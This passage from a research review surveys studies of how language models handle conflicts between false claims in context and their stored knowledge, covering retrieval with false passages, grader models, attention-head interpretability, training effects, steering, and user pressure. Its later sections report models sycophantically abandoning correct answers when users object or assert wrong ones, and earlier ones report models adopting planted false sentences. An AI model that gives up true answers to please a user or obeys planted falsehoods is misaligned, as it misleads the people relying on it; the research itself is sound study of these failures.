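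Prior commitment helped only when the model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn. Claude and GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence in about 85% of cases. When a single user message instead told the model what it had supposedly said before, the rates were 94.2% for Claude and 98.2% for GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that the models distinguish their own words from a user's report of them, a simple kind of source monitoring. But only the version with the model's own turn included the words "New source disagrees", and pointing out the disagreement may have made the models more careful.

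### Did the models give up something they knew?

Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. In many cases, the model had no correct stored answer for the false sentence to replace, and switching from one wrong answer to another does not lower accuracy.

This objection matters less than it seems to, at least for the lone sentence. Claude answered 234 of the 450 questions correctly without a document, and it followed the false sentence on all but 4. Even if it knew the answers to those 4, it gave up at least 230 correct answers. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 gave up at least 272 of its 279. Claude followed the false sentence less often after stating its own answer, but it must still have abandoned more than two thirds of its correct answers.

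A stronger objection is that the models may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise and repeated the name without accepting it as true. The false sentence appears in the user's message with no sign that it comes from a document, so the models have no author or publisher to assess.

The instruction to use stored knowledge supports this objection. When given it, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost never repeated the false sentence, even though it was still in the document, so the sentence had neither erased their stored answers nor blocked access to them. In the first section's terms, they had followed the claim without believing it. Llama and DeepSeek still repeated the claim in half or more of their classifiable answers, so compliance explains their behavior less completely. However, the instruction both changed the task and warned that the document might be wrong. A test with only the warning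 would show whether models discount a doubtful source when nobody tells them what to use instead.

A result from Xie and colleagues also suggests that models treat a document as a sign of what the task is. They gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage with questions it had already answered from stored knowledge. With the passage present, it gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. ChatGPT probably took the passage as the material it was supposed to answer from, since the passage didn't contradict its stored answers and so gave no evidence that they were wrong.

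Research on human memory led to two conflicting predictions about well-known facts. When shown only a single sentence that contradicted a fact, Claude and GPT-5.5 resembled Fazio and Marsh's readers, who repeated errors from stories even when they had known the right answer. After a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to abandon well-known facts, as Loftus's view of strong and weak memories would suggest.

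However, fame is an imperfect measure of how firmly a model has stored a fact. Models are also more likely to be right about famous subjects, and a model has good reason to switch if its first answer was wrong. The study separates right from wrong first answers only for prompts that restated the model's answer in a single message. With those prompts, Llama followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where its first answer was wrong and 56.6% where it was right. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the difference was about 2 points or less.

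Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the older studies to coherence, because swapped names leave clues that a passage was altered and freshly written passages don't. That is plausible, but the lone sentences in the 2026 study contain no explanation or supporting detail, and several models followed them almost every time. An isolated claim doesn't need to be persuasive if nothing else in the context contradicts it. Some of the study's sentences were absurd, and Llama rejected one that made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

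### Tasks that specify the source

Sun and colleagues varied the task more systematically. They had models copy from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from stored knowledge alone, or report both the passage's answer and the one from stored knowledge. They also gave models two contradictory passages, as a search system might, and expected them to mention both answers. In most of these tests, the model first wrote an explanation and then chose from four options.

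When GPT-5.2 had to use stored knowledge, it answered 89.2% of questions correctly if the passage agreed with that knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage and to 71.8% with an implausible one, such as the story of the alien dance party on Phobos. Varying how strongly the instructions were worded changed the scores but not this pattern.

These results look much worse than those of GPT-5.5, which almost never repeated the false sentence when Jeripity Venkata told it to rely on its own knowledge. But the two tests used different models and different kinds of passages. A random film director is easier to dismiss than a coherent passage with a credible answer, and GPT-5.5 also received a warning about errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from existing collections in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, but they counted only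 the model's earlier answer as correct. A model that switched may therefore have failed to follow the instruction and still given an answer that some reliable source supports.

Stored knowledge also interfered when GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge. An instruction to use one source therefore reduces the influence of the other but doesn't remove it, which fits fairly well with the evidence on how warnings affect people.

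The researchers also tried to make plausible passages more convincing, either by explaining why the stored answer was wrong or by repeating the passage. Both methods improved performance when models were supposed to answer from the passage and hurt it when they were supposed to use stored knowledge, though repetition hurt it less than explanations did.

Some questions came with two contradictory passages, and the right response was to report both sides. In 23% of the errors on these questions, the model gave only the answer that contradicted its stored knowledge. That share rose to 48% when the passage supporting that answer appeared several times. The models thus gave the copies extra weight, although a copy adds no evidence.

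### Telling a model that a function is gone

Context-memory conflicts arise in programming when a software library changes after a model's training ends. A model may have seen thousands of programs that call a function the latest version no longer has. The programmer can describe the change in the prompt, but the model then has to apply it while solving a different problem. This makes programming a better test of whether a model uses a claim than asking the model to repeat it.

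Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had three small Llama 3 models write Python programs and recorded which functions the models used. The researchers then told the models that one of these functions no longer existed and set the same task again. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, still used the function in about 83% of cases. When the message offered a replacement that worked identically, the model used only the old function in 52% of cases, only the new one in 26%, and both in 14%.

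The announcements were invented, and some were hard to believe. Python's developers are very unlikely to remove a basic operator, for example, and the 8-billion model ignored about nine in ten announcements that they had. Models of this size are also far weaker than the ones programmers use now, so the 83% shouldn't be taken as a current failure rate. The experiment does show that the high context-following rates in question answering don't extend to every use of a claim. When a model answers a question about *Supercock*, the false name is the obvious thing to write next, but when it writes a program, it has to apply the notice at the point where it would normally use a familiar function.

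How well known a fact was also affected the same 8-billion-parameter model much more than it affected Claude or GPT-5.5. The model accepted a plainly stated false Olympic champion in 77% of cases but a false capital city in fewer than 1%.

### Grading against an answer the model thinks is wrong

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. The reference may contradict the grader's stored knowledge, perhaps because the fact has changed since the grader was trained. In this task, the grader should follow the reference even if it is false.

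Sun and colleagues came across the problem in their own evaluation. A model was asked whether toothache could be treated at home, and it faithfully summarised a passage that recommended motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o was supposed to grade the summary by comparing it with the reference answer, which was "Yes", but marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Each question had one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Half of the candidates should therefore pass, so a grader that guesses will be right 50% of the time.

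On a set of school science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of candidate answers correctly with the original reference answers and 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. Across the graders, the worst errors were rejections of candidate answers that clearly matched the reference but contradicted the grader's stored knowledge. When the researchers used a grader's own mistaken answer as the replacement reference, the problem almost disappeared, so the graders could follow the procedure.

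Here the grader relied on stored knowledge despite an explicit instruction to use the context, whereas a single false sentence had earlier overridden stored knowledge without any instruction. The word "correct" may partly explain the difference. A grader has to judge whether an answer is correct, which encourages it to check the facts, while answering a question about a film director only requires giving a name.

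Plausible replacements caused fewer grading errors than random ones, much as models had agreed more often with fluent passages than with swapped names. Replacements with famous people caused more errors than those with obscure people. Graders also made more errors on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. Augenstein's group found the reverse when models answered questions rather than graded answers. Contradicting text changed their answers about static facts more easily, so the effect of the kind of fact may depend on the task.

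A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points when the replacements were random, but reduced it when they were plausible. More reasoning apparently gave the model more opportunity to use its stored knowledge.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, which counts against Sun and colleagues' suspicion that stronger models might make this problem worse. Training a model to reason also seems to help more than asking it to. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen 3, a model with 30 billion weights, lost 49.3 points, while the version trained to reason before answering lost 13.8.

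### Artificial conflicts and real web pages

Almost all the conflicts described so far are artificial. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had investigated and searched the web for evidence about them. People then judged whether each of 5,490 pieces of text supported or refuted the claim, and half of the texts did neither.

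The artificial passages in two popular test sets differ from these pages in predictability and hedging. One set consists of short template sentences such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", and the other is Xie and colleagues' collection of generated passages. Hagström and colleagues measured each text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard for a model to predict. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, perplexity averaged 173 for the template sentences, 16 for the web texts and about 8 for the generated passages. Over a third of the web texts contained hedging words, compared with 15% of the generated passages and almost none of the templates.

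Conflicts were less common in the real material, though Hagström and colleagues overstate this by calling them "rare". They compared each text's stance with the verdict Llama had given without any evidence. Of the texts that supported a claim, 58% contradicted Llama's verdict, compared with 97% in the template set. But supporting texts made up only about a sixth of the collection, and claims on fact-checking sites are probably more contentious than the average question to a chatbot.

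To measure how far evidence moved a model, the researchers compared the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" with and without the text. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest change possible. If a model gave "False" a probability of 0.2 alone and 0.6 after reading a refutation, it had covered half of the distance to 1:

(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

A fall in probability is measured as a fraction of the starting probability. The score is the average of the three changes, counting any change in the wrong direction as negative, and ranges from −1 to 1. Refuting texts often produced negative scores on the artificial sets, meaning that the models moved away from the evidence, but seldom did so with real pages.

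Features that had seemed important in artificial tests explained little on real pages. How strongly a text influenced the models had almost no relation to its similarity to the claim or its references to outside sources. Llama responded less to long refutations and more to those from fact-checking sites. The researchers suspect that fact-checkers combine several helpful qualities, such as direct language and arguments aimed at the exact claim, and that tests of one feature at a time would miss the combined effect. These are correlations from two fairly small models, Llama and the older Pythia, so they don't establish what a current chatbot would do with the same pages.

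Evgenii Kortukov and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, also tested models with realistic documents. The models corrected their answers more reliably than artificial tests would suggest, but they were more likely to keep a wrong stored answer if the document mentioned it, even in passing. Web pages often mention a mistaken belief to correct it, so this could make some corrections less effective.

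The prompt, at least, had as large an effect with real documents as with invented ones. Llama's average score on the web texts was 0.84 with a prompt that included three worked examples and 0.34 with a plain request to judge the claim. The researchers had chosen the longer prompt because it made models use the evidence more, and they had based that choice partly on tests with some of the same material. Even so, changing the prompt more than doubled the influence of the same evidence.

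## A false capital city: inside the network and in training

Researchers have studied how a prompt can change a model's answer without changing its weights by tracing how false sentences are processed in open models, whose internal calculations anyone can record and alter. The standard example is the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The candidates for the next word are London and Warsaw.

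### How two answers reach the same place

The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, the token's running state (researchers call it the residual stream). The state passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Pythia-1.4b, an open research model with 1.4 billion weights, has 24 layers.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a processed copy of the heavily weighted ones to the current token's state. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in the feed-forward parts. Pythia-1.4b has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, 384 in all.

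The answer depends on the state of the last token, the one after "A". That token contains nothing about Poland, so attention heads must bring that information to it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads that carry a country's name to the final position. One of them can also turn the name into a capital by itself. Other heads can copy "London" from the first sentence, so the final state can contain both Warsaw and London.

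The last step converts this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because every component only adds to the state, researchers can split the scores into the contributions of individual heads. The difference between two scores also determines how much more likely one word is than the other (the logarithm here is the natural one):

log P(London) − log P(Warsaw) = score of London − score of Warsaw

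Suppose one head contributes −3 to this difference, another contributes +2, and everything else contributes −0.5. The sum is −1.5, which makes Warsaw about 4.5 times as likely as London.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated such contributions for 200 prompts. Pythia-1.4b had answered half of them with the stored capital and half with the city in the prompt. Some heads, which the researchers named memory heads, consistently favoured the stored answer, while others, the in-context heads, favoured the city in the prompt.

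They then multiplied the output of a single head by a constant while the model was answering. Multiplying the output of a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 worked best. Across all 62,992 prompts, this raised the share of answers that gave the city in the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share that gave the stored capital from 43% to 4%.

Multiplying the head's contribution by a negative number reverses it, whereas multiplying by 0 would only remove it. In the invented example, the contribution changes from −3 to +2.1, which raises the sum to +3.6 and makes London about 37 times as likely as Warsaw. So the experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but not that the model normally depends on that head alone.

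Pushing the model toward the stored capital worked much less well. When Yu and colleagues amplified the same head, the stored capital's share rose only from 43% to 50%. They suggest that adjusting attention heads may not be enough to bring out the stored answer, since the facts are mostly in the feed-forward layers.

The head is also more specialised than the name "memory head" suggests. Its weights mainly promote geographical words. On a wider collection of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, the same adjustment led the model to give fewer stored answers, fewer context answers and more invalid ones. The head apparently helps the model recall places and isn't a general switch between memory and context.

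Pythia's training data is public, so Yu and colleagues could also search it. The model kept the stored capital more often for countries that the data mentioned frequently. It was also less likely to accept a false capital whose name appeared often there, so it accepted Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is reasonable, because a city well known as the capital of one country is unlikely to be the capital of another.

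### Heads that switch sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether a memory head keeps its role when the false claim takes a different form. They gave Gemma, a small Google model, either a single sentence stating a false capital or a coherent passage supporting it. Then they removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero. The table shows the change in the false capital's probability, in percentage points, after removing each of the four strongest memory heads.

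| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

With the single sentence, removing any of these heads helped the false answer, so all four had been supporting the stored one. With the passage, removing either of the last two hurt the false answer, so those two were now supporting it.

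This can happen because a head's output depends on the state it receives from earlier layers, and a passage produces different states than a sentence does. For the same reason, the effects of removing several heads don't simply add up. Under the coherent passage, the stored answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the single most useful head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, even though removing any one of the ten by itself helped.

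Li and colleagues also worked out mathematically how one head can serve both sources. They considered a network of two layers that learns two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject. The other is to copy, when a word appears for the second time, whatever followed it the first time. A single head in the second layer can learn both, and a prompt with material for both tasks then sets them against each other. The network gives the stored answer if

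e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃

and the context answer if the right side is larger. C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the head gives to the word it could copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the recalled fact. If C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the context side comes to 7.4 and the stored side to 5.4, so the network copies. If more practice with the fact raises C₄ to 3, the stored side comes to 8.2 and the network recalls the fact instead.

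This formula compares two strengths and has no term for whether the writer is reliable. The writer's reliability might affect a real model's answer, but prompts like the one about Poland couldn't show whether it does, because they don't mention a writer.

### Watching the answer form

Normally a model converts its running state into word scores only after the last layer. With a method called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion after every layer, as if the network ended there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to calculate, after each layer ℓ,

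Δ(ℓ) = log P(context answer) − log P(stored answer)

A value of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and a positive value means that the context's answer is more likely. The numbers below, again invented, show how the measure might change across the layers of a 24-layer model.

| After layer | P(London) | P(Warsaw) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | +0.4 |
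| 18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.6 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.12 | +1.6 |

After layer 18, Warsaw is five times as likely as London. By the end the ratio is reversed, so something in the last six layers must have caused the change.

In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The first half may still contribute. The logit lens uses a conversion suited to the final state, so it can't read relevant information that an early layer may hold in another form. The published values are also averages over 500 prompts, and an average near 0 could hide strong results in opposite directions on individual prompts.

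Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the running state in three Llama 3 models, whether an answer relied on stored knowledge or on the prompt. The classifier was more accurate in later layers. But when they trained it on questions about capitals and Olympic champions and tested it on programming tasks, its accuracy was close to chance in most layers. Its best result was 80.65%, in the largest model, which probably overstates how well the method works because it is the highest score from many layers. The classifier also identifies only which source the model is using, not whether the sources disagree.

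### One claim, 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues mainly wanted to test how far Yu and colleagues' results hold for other models. Larger models relied more on stored knowledge. Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of stored answers was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is partly because small models often have no correct answer stored.

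The effect of a country's fame was less consistent. It appeared clearly in 17 of the models but was absent in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and 32B. One possible reason is that models trained on far more text than Pythia learn the facts about even obscure countries well. Another is that the researchers' measure of fame, based on general word counts, doesn't match Qwen3's private training data.

A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised the share of context answers in every model, by 1 to 57 points and typically by 19. The largest increase was in the Qwen3 8B base model, from 39% to 97%. These increases don't necessarily mean that the passage made the claim more convincing, because unrelated text can also raise the rate. Inserting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8b's rate from 29% to 93%. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models,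 the same text lowered the rate, by up to 39 points.

Two other changes to the prompt make the copying in small models easy to see. Writing the false sentence twice made every Pythia model prefer the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. When the sentence became "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the city named in the sentence in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without the "not". It was evidently picking up the city's name without using what the sentence said about it. In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" lowered the rate from 51% to 9%.

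The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3 14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt ended with the usual question. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the stored capital in 95% of cases, perhaps because "of course" normally introduces something that everyone knows. (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but its results give 95. The lower figure probably comes from a smaller test on the Pythia models.) A context-following rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a rate measured with one template is weak evidence of how the model will respond to another.

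### How training text sets the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Because they controlled all the text, they could change one feature of it at a time. They tested whether a network could recall a person it had trained on, whether it could read the details of an unfamiliar person from the context, and what it did when a biography contradicted what it had learned.

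Networks learned to recall facts but not to use the context when each training document stated a fact only once. When documents stated each fact twice, in different words, the networks learned both skills, because they could use the first mention to predict the second. But when the context conflicted with a stored fact, these networks followed the context, even if they had learned the fact very well.

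Real text contains mistakes, so Kim and colleagues made the first mention wrong in 1% of cases. As training went on, the networks came to prefer stored knowledge. Even this few errors can matter, because copying the first mention is then right only 99% of the time, and recall works better once its accuracy passes 99%. This resembles the odds calculation in the first section, with a reliability learned in training. However, the network learned one reliability for all documents, because the errors were random and nothing in the text distinguished a careful writer from a careless one.

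The mistakes also led the networks to use the context less and less, and by the end they could copy only 31.5% of the details of unfamiliar people from it. This figure was 84.0% when some people appeared far more often than others, as they do in real text. Presumably these networks kept copying from the context because they could not memorise the rarely mentioned people so well. They ended up relying on recall for frequently mentioned people and on the context for rarely mentioned ones.

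Developers usually try to remove repetition and errors from training data, but Kim and colleagues warn that doing so too thoroughly could make a model worse at handling conflicts. Their networks were tiny and learned only four kinds of fact, so this is a hypothesis about large models. But saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training show that it also preferred the context at first and later shifted toward stored knowledge.

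### What post-training changes

Post-training can undo much of this. Kim and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies.

| Model | Stored answers, before and after | Context answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% → 18% | 5% → 78% |
| Olmo-7B | 55% → 21% | 39% → 72% |

Before tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave the context's answer in 5% of these tests, but in 70% of the tests that Fouilhé and colleagues ran with a single false sentence. So the size of the change may also depend on the prompts.

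The direction also varies in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and 5.0 points in the version of Ministral-3 trained to reason. In Ministral-3 Instruct, the ordinary assistant version, it raised the share by 20.9 points. Some individual changes were much larger. On questions about who wrote a book, for example, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3 8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 Instruct 8B. To keep the comparison equal, the researchers gave all the models plain text without role tags, so assistants may behave differently in the chat format they were trained to use.

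Comparing models only before and after tuning also misses changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. The share of conflicts in which Llama 2 7B followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard tests kept improving, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the decline.

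Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for why tuning reduced the model's reliance on context. The model still became less likely to answer with a false capital from the context after they removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, which might have taught it new facts. Reliance on the context also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a context, in case there had been too few of them. But it hardly fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context.

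An example of the harmful kind pairs an overview of Lionel Messi's career with a question about which country he plays for. The model can answer without reading the overview, whereas it would have to read a table of players' scores to rank them. Early in tuning, the model makes most of its errors on examples like the table, and correcting them strengthens its use of the context. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like the Messi question, where stored knowledge helps.

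Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied a related loss in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. Few examples in each of the three tuning datasets they checked needed their context, and they think this teaches models to give the user's text less weight. When they added a special marker to the examples that did need it, models learned to use the context more whenever the marker was present.

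The more obvious remedy is to add examples in which the context contradicts a known fact. Goyal and colleagues tried this with swapped names like those Longpre's group used. It helped on biographies with swapped details, which closely resemble the added examples, but not when the model had to end a famous saying with the wrong word. In one of the two datasets they tried, it also reduced accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%. The passages in that test are true, and the added examples had trained the model for false ones.

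Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the share of errors in post-training text according to how the model will be used. In their small networks, training on more errors increased reliance on stored knowledge, and training on clean text reduced it. A model that reads the open web would train with more errors than one that reads a curated legal database. But this would still set a single level of trust for everything the model reads.

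### Rewarding the better source

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, tried to teach a model to decide case by case whether to rely on a document or on its stored knowledge. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. In the standard version, the prompt always includes the document and the model seldom answers from stored knowledge, so training has few such answers to reward.

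Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, also has the model answer each question without the document. It then inserts the document and adjusts the probability that the model gives the same answer. The method raises this probability if the stored answer earns more reward than the average answer to the same prompt. If the stored answer earns less, the method reduces the penalty so that the model doesn't stop using its stored knowledge altogether. Half of the training passages on such conflicts were true and half were false.

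The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered questions that take several steps of reasoning. The true and false passages accompanied different sets of questions.

| Method | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the passage | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Passage in an ordinary prompt | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

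The new method scored 17 points higher than standard reinforcement learning on false passages and 2.5 points lower on true ones. The 22.89-point gain in the paper's abstract is an average for false passages on questions the model could already answer without help.

It isn't clear that the model achieved this by choosing between sources. If it had only learned to ignore false passages, it should have scored about 26% on them, as it did without any passage. It scored 18 points higher, perhaps because training made it better at this kind of question or because the false passages contained some useful true details. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model could earn it by learning when its own knowledge is reliable, without learning what makes a document trustworthy.

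### Steering a finished model

Steering changes a model's internal state while it answers, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues developed a steering method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to avoid interference between attention heads. The model first processes the prompt without steering, and the software saves the outputs of a few selected heads. In a second run, the software adds positive or negative multiples of these saved outputs to the same heads.

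Li and colleagues chose the heads using only four examples about capitals and then tested them on six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and company founders. The table shows Gemma's average share of correct answers.

| Method | No false claim | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

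Gemma almost never answered correctly after a false passage, but with JuICE it did so nearly as often as when there was no false passage. The stored answers were therefore still available, as a misled witness's original memory may be.

JuICE can also strengthen the context's influence on a model's answers. On five tests in which the context's answer counted as correct, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%. But when the original names in the passages had been swapped, Llama 3 8B still followed the context in only 35.3% of cases with JuICE, up from 18.5% without it.

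Another approach adds a fixed list of numbers to the state:

new state = old state + α × v

To find v, researchers average the states from two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. The size of α sets how strongly the states are shifted, and its sign sets which way. Researchers use similar methods to look for traces of a user's opinion or of a text's apparent role. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) looks for a single steering direction that works across several types of conflict, and it cites earlier evidence that steering can fail when the prompts differ from those used to find the direction.

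Other results have been modest. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that steering gave partial control in a test on 80 examples, with gains that varied by model. Steering the output of the attention heads worked less well than steering the full state. Bae and colleagues improved on a random baseline by at most 12.6%, and their success depended on the model's size, the task and the direction of steering.

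*Parameters vs. Context* presents CK-PLUG, which detects a conflict by measuring how a document changes the model's uncertainty, then shifts the probabilities of the next token toward either the document or the model's stored knowledge. When Lin and colleagues tried it on simple questions with false passages, Qwen2.5 7B answered 7.9% correctly, compared with 11.3% without it. A different value of CK-PLUG's adjustable setting might have raised accuracy on these questions, but perhaps lowered it on questions with true passages.

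Every method that pushes a model toward a source chosen in advance has the same difficulty. Someone must first know whether the document or the stored answer is right.

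## A user who says the right answer is wrong

In a conversation, the contradiction often comes from the user after the model has answered. The user may have information the model lacks, such as what is on their screen, or may be mistaken.

User pressure comes in three forms that carry different amounts of evidence. An empty challenge, such as "Are you sure?", names no other answer. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the model should normally keep its answer. The weight of a stated wrong answer, such as "I think it's London", depends on how much the user is likely to know. Repeated insistence should add little to the first objection, because objections from the same user are not independent evidence.

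### Challenges with and without an answer

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek each made two of the models, all from 2024 and 2025. After each judgment, the user either asked "Are you sure?" and invited the model to reconsider, or called the model wrong and asserted the opposite. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. Asserting the opposite turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of trials.

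Those percentages understate how often models gave up right answers, because they also count trials in which the model was wrong from the start. Initial accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 73.5%. After the counter-claim, GPT-4.1 gave up 23% of its right answers and DeepSeek V3 gave up 53%.

The user always asserted the opposite of the model's answer, so the user was right whenever the model was wrong. On average, the models changed about 32% of their right answers but only 15% of their wrong ones. The user's objections lowered accuracy for all six models, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. With only two possible answers, these reversals imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3.

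Agreement with the user doesn't explain the whole pattern. When the user made the counter-claim, o3's accuracy on fake reviews fell from 73% to 55%, but its accuracy on genuine reviews didn't fall. The objection apparently pushed models toward calling reviews genuine, which most of them already did too often. The study's title refers to agents, but the models used no tools and had only short conversations.

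In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated a user's objection from the alternative answer that usually comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation, varying the user's second message.

| User's second message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
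| Calls the answer wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Calls the answer wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| Calls the answer wrong and states the correct one | 15 | 65 |

The empty challenge cost the model 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy halved, from 59.5% to 30%. Such a message gives the model a reason to leave its answer but nowhere to go. On a question with two options, "that's wrong" at least points to the other one, but on an open trivia question it leaves every other name in the world. (Most of the right answers that models lost after hearing the correct answer are scoring errors, in which the model had only changed the form of a name.)

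Qwen2.5-7B abandoned far more correct answers than Jittham's models did when the user challenged them without giving a reason. It is a much smaller model, and "I think that's wrong" is a stronger message than "Are you sure?" because it asserts an error.

Errors that remained after the question was repeated once were also hard to correct. Tran followed 81 such cases. Repeating the question further, up to the fifth turn, corrected two, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The model presumably had no better answer stored, so expressing doubt could not produce one.

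Surprisingly, the table also shows that a user's wrong answer overturned 77 right answers when given alone, but only 30 when the user also said the model was wrong. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found something similar in five newer models that answered questions about images, such as the time on a clock or a detail in a pathology slide. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. The user's wrong answer came with the question in one version and after the model's reply in the other.

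Stating the wrong answer plainly was usually most effective. When the statement came with the question, it overturned between 31% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 79% (GPT-5.4 Mini) of right answers. When it came afterwards, the range was 31% to 68%. When the wrong answer came with the question, presenting it as the user's firm conviction was least effective in four of the five models. This overturned only 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers, compared with 60% for the plain statement.

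One possible reason is that "I'm convinced that" marks a sentence as somebody's opinion, while a bare statement reads like a fact. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it was wrong may likewise have marked the claim as disputed. This would be a crude kind of source monitoring, in which the model takes a claim's source into account only when the wording draws attention to it.

Answering before the user suggested a wrong answer made some models, but not all, less likely to give up the right one. Averaged over all five kinds of pressure, Grok 4.2 gave up 37% of right answers when the wrong one came with the question and 11% when it came after the model had answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40% and 51%. In Jeripity Venkata's tests with false documents, answering first made all five models more resistant, though some only slightly.

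### Twenty-five turns with a stubborn user

A real user who disagrees may keep arguing after the first message. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a user who is sincerely mistaken and never concedes. The conversation opens with a question based on a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement.

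The conversation ends after 25 turns or as soon as the model gives way. Tang and colleagues count the model as giving way only if it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Merely flattering the user or dropping the correction doesn't count. The table shows the running total for 100 questions.

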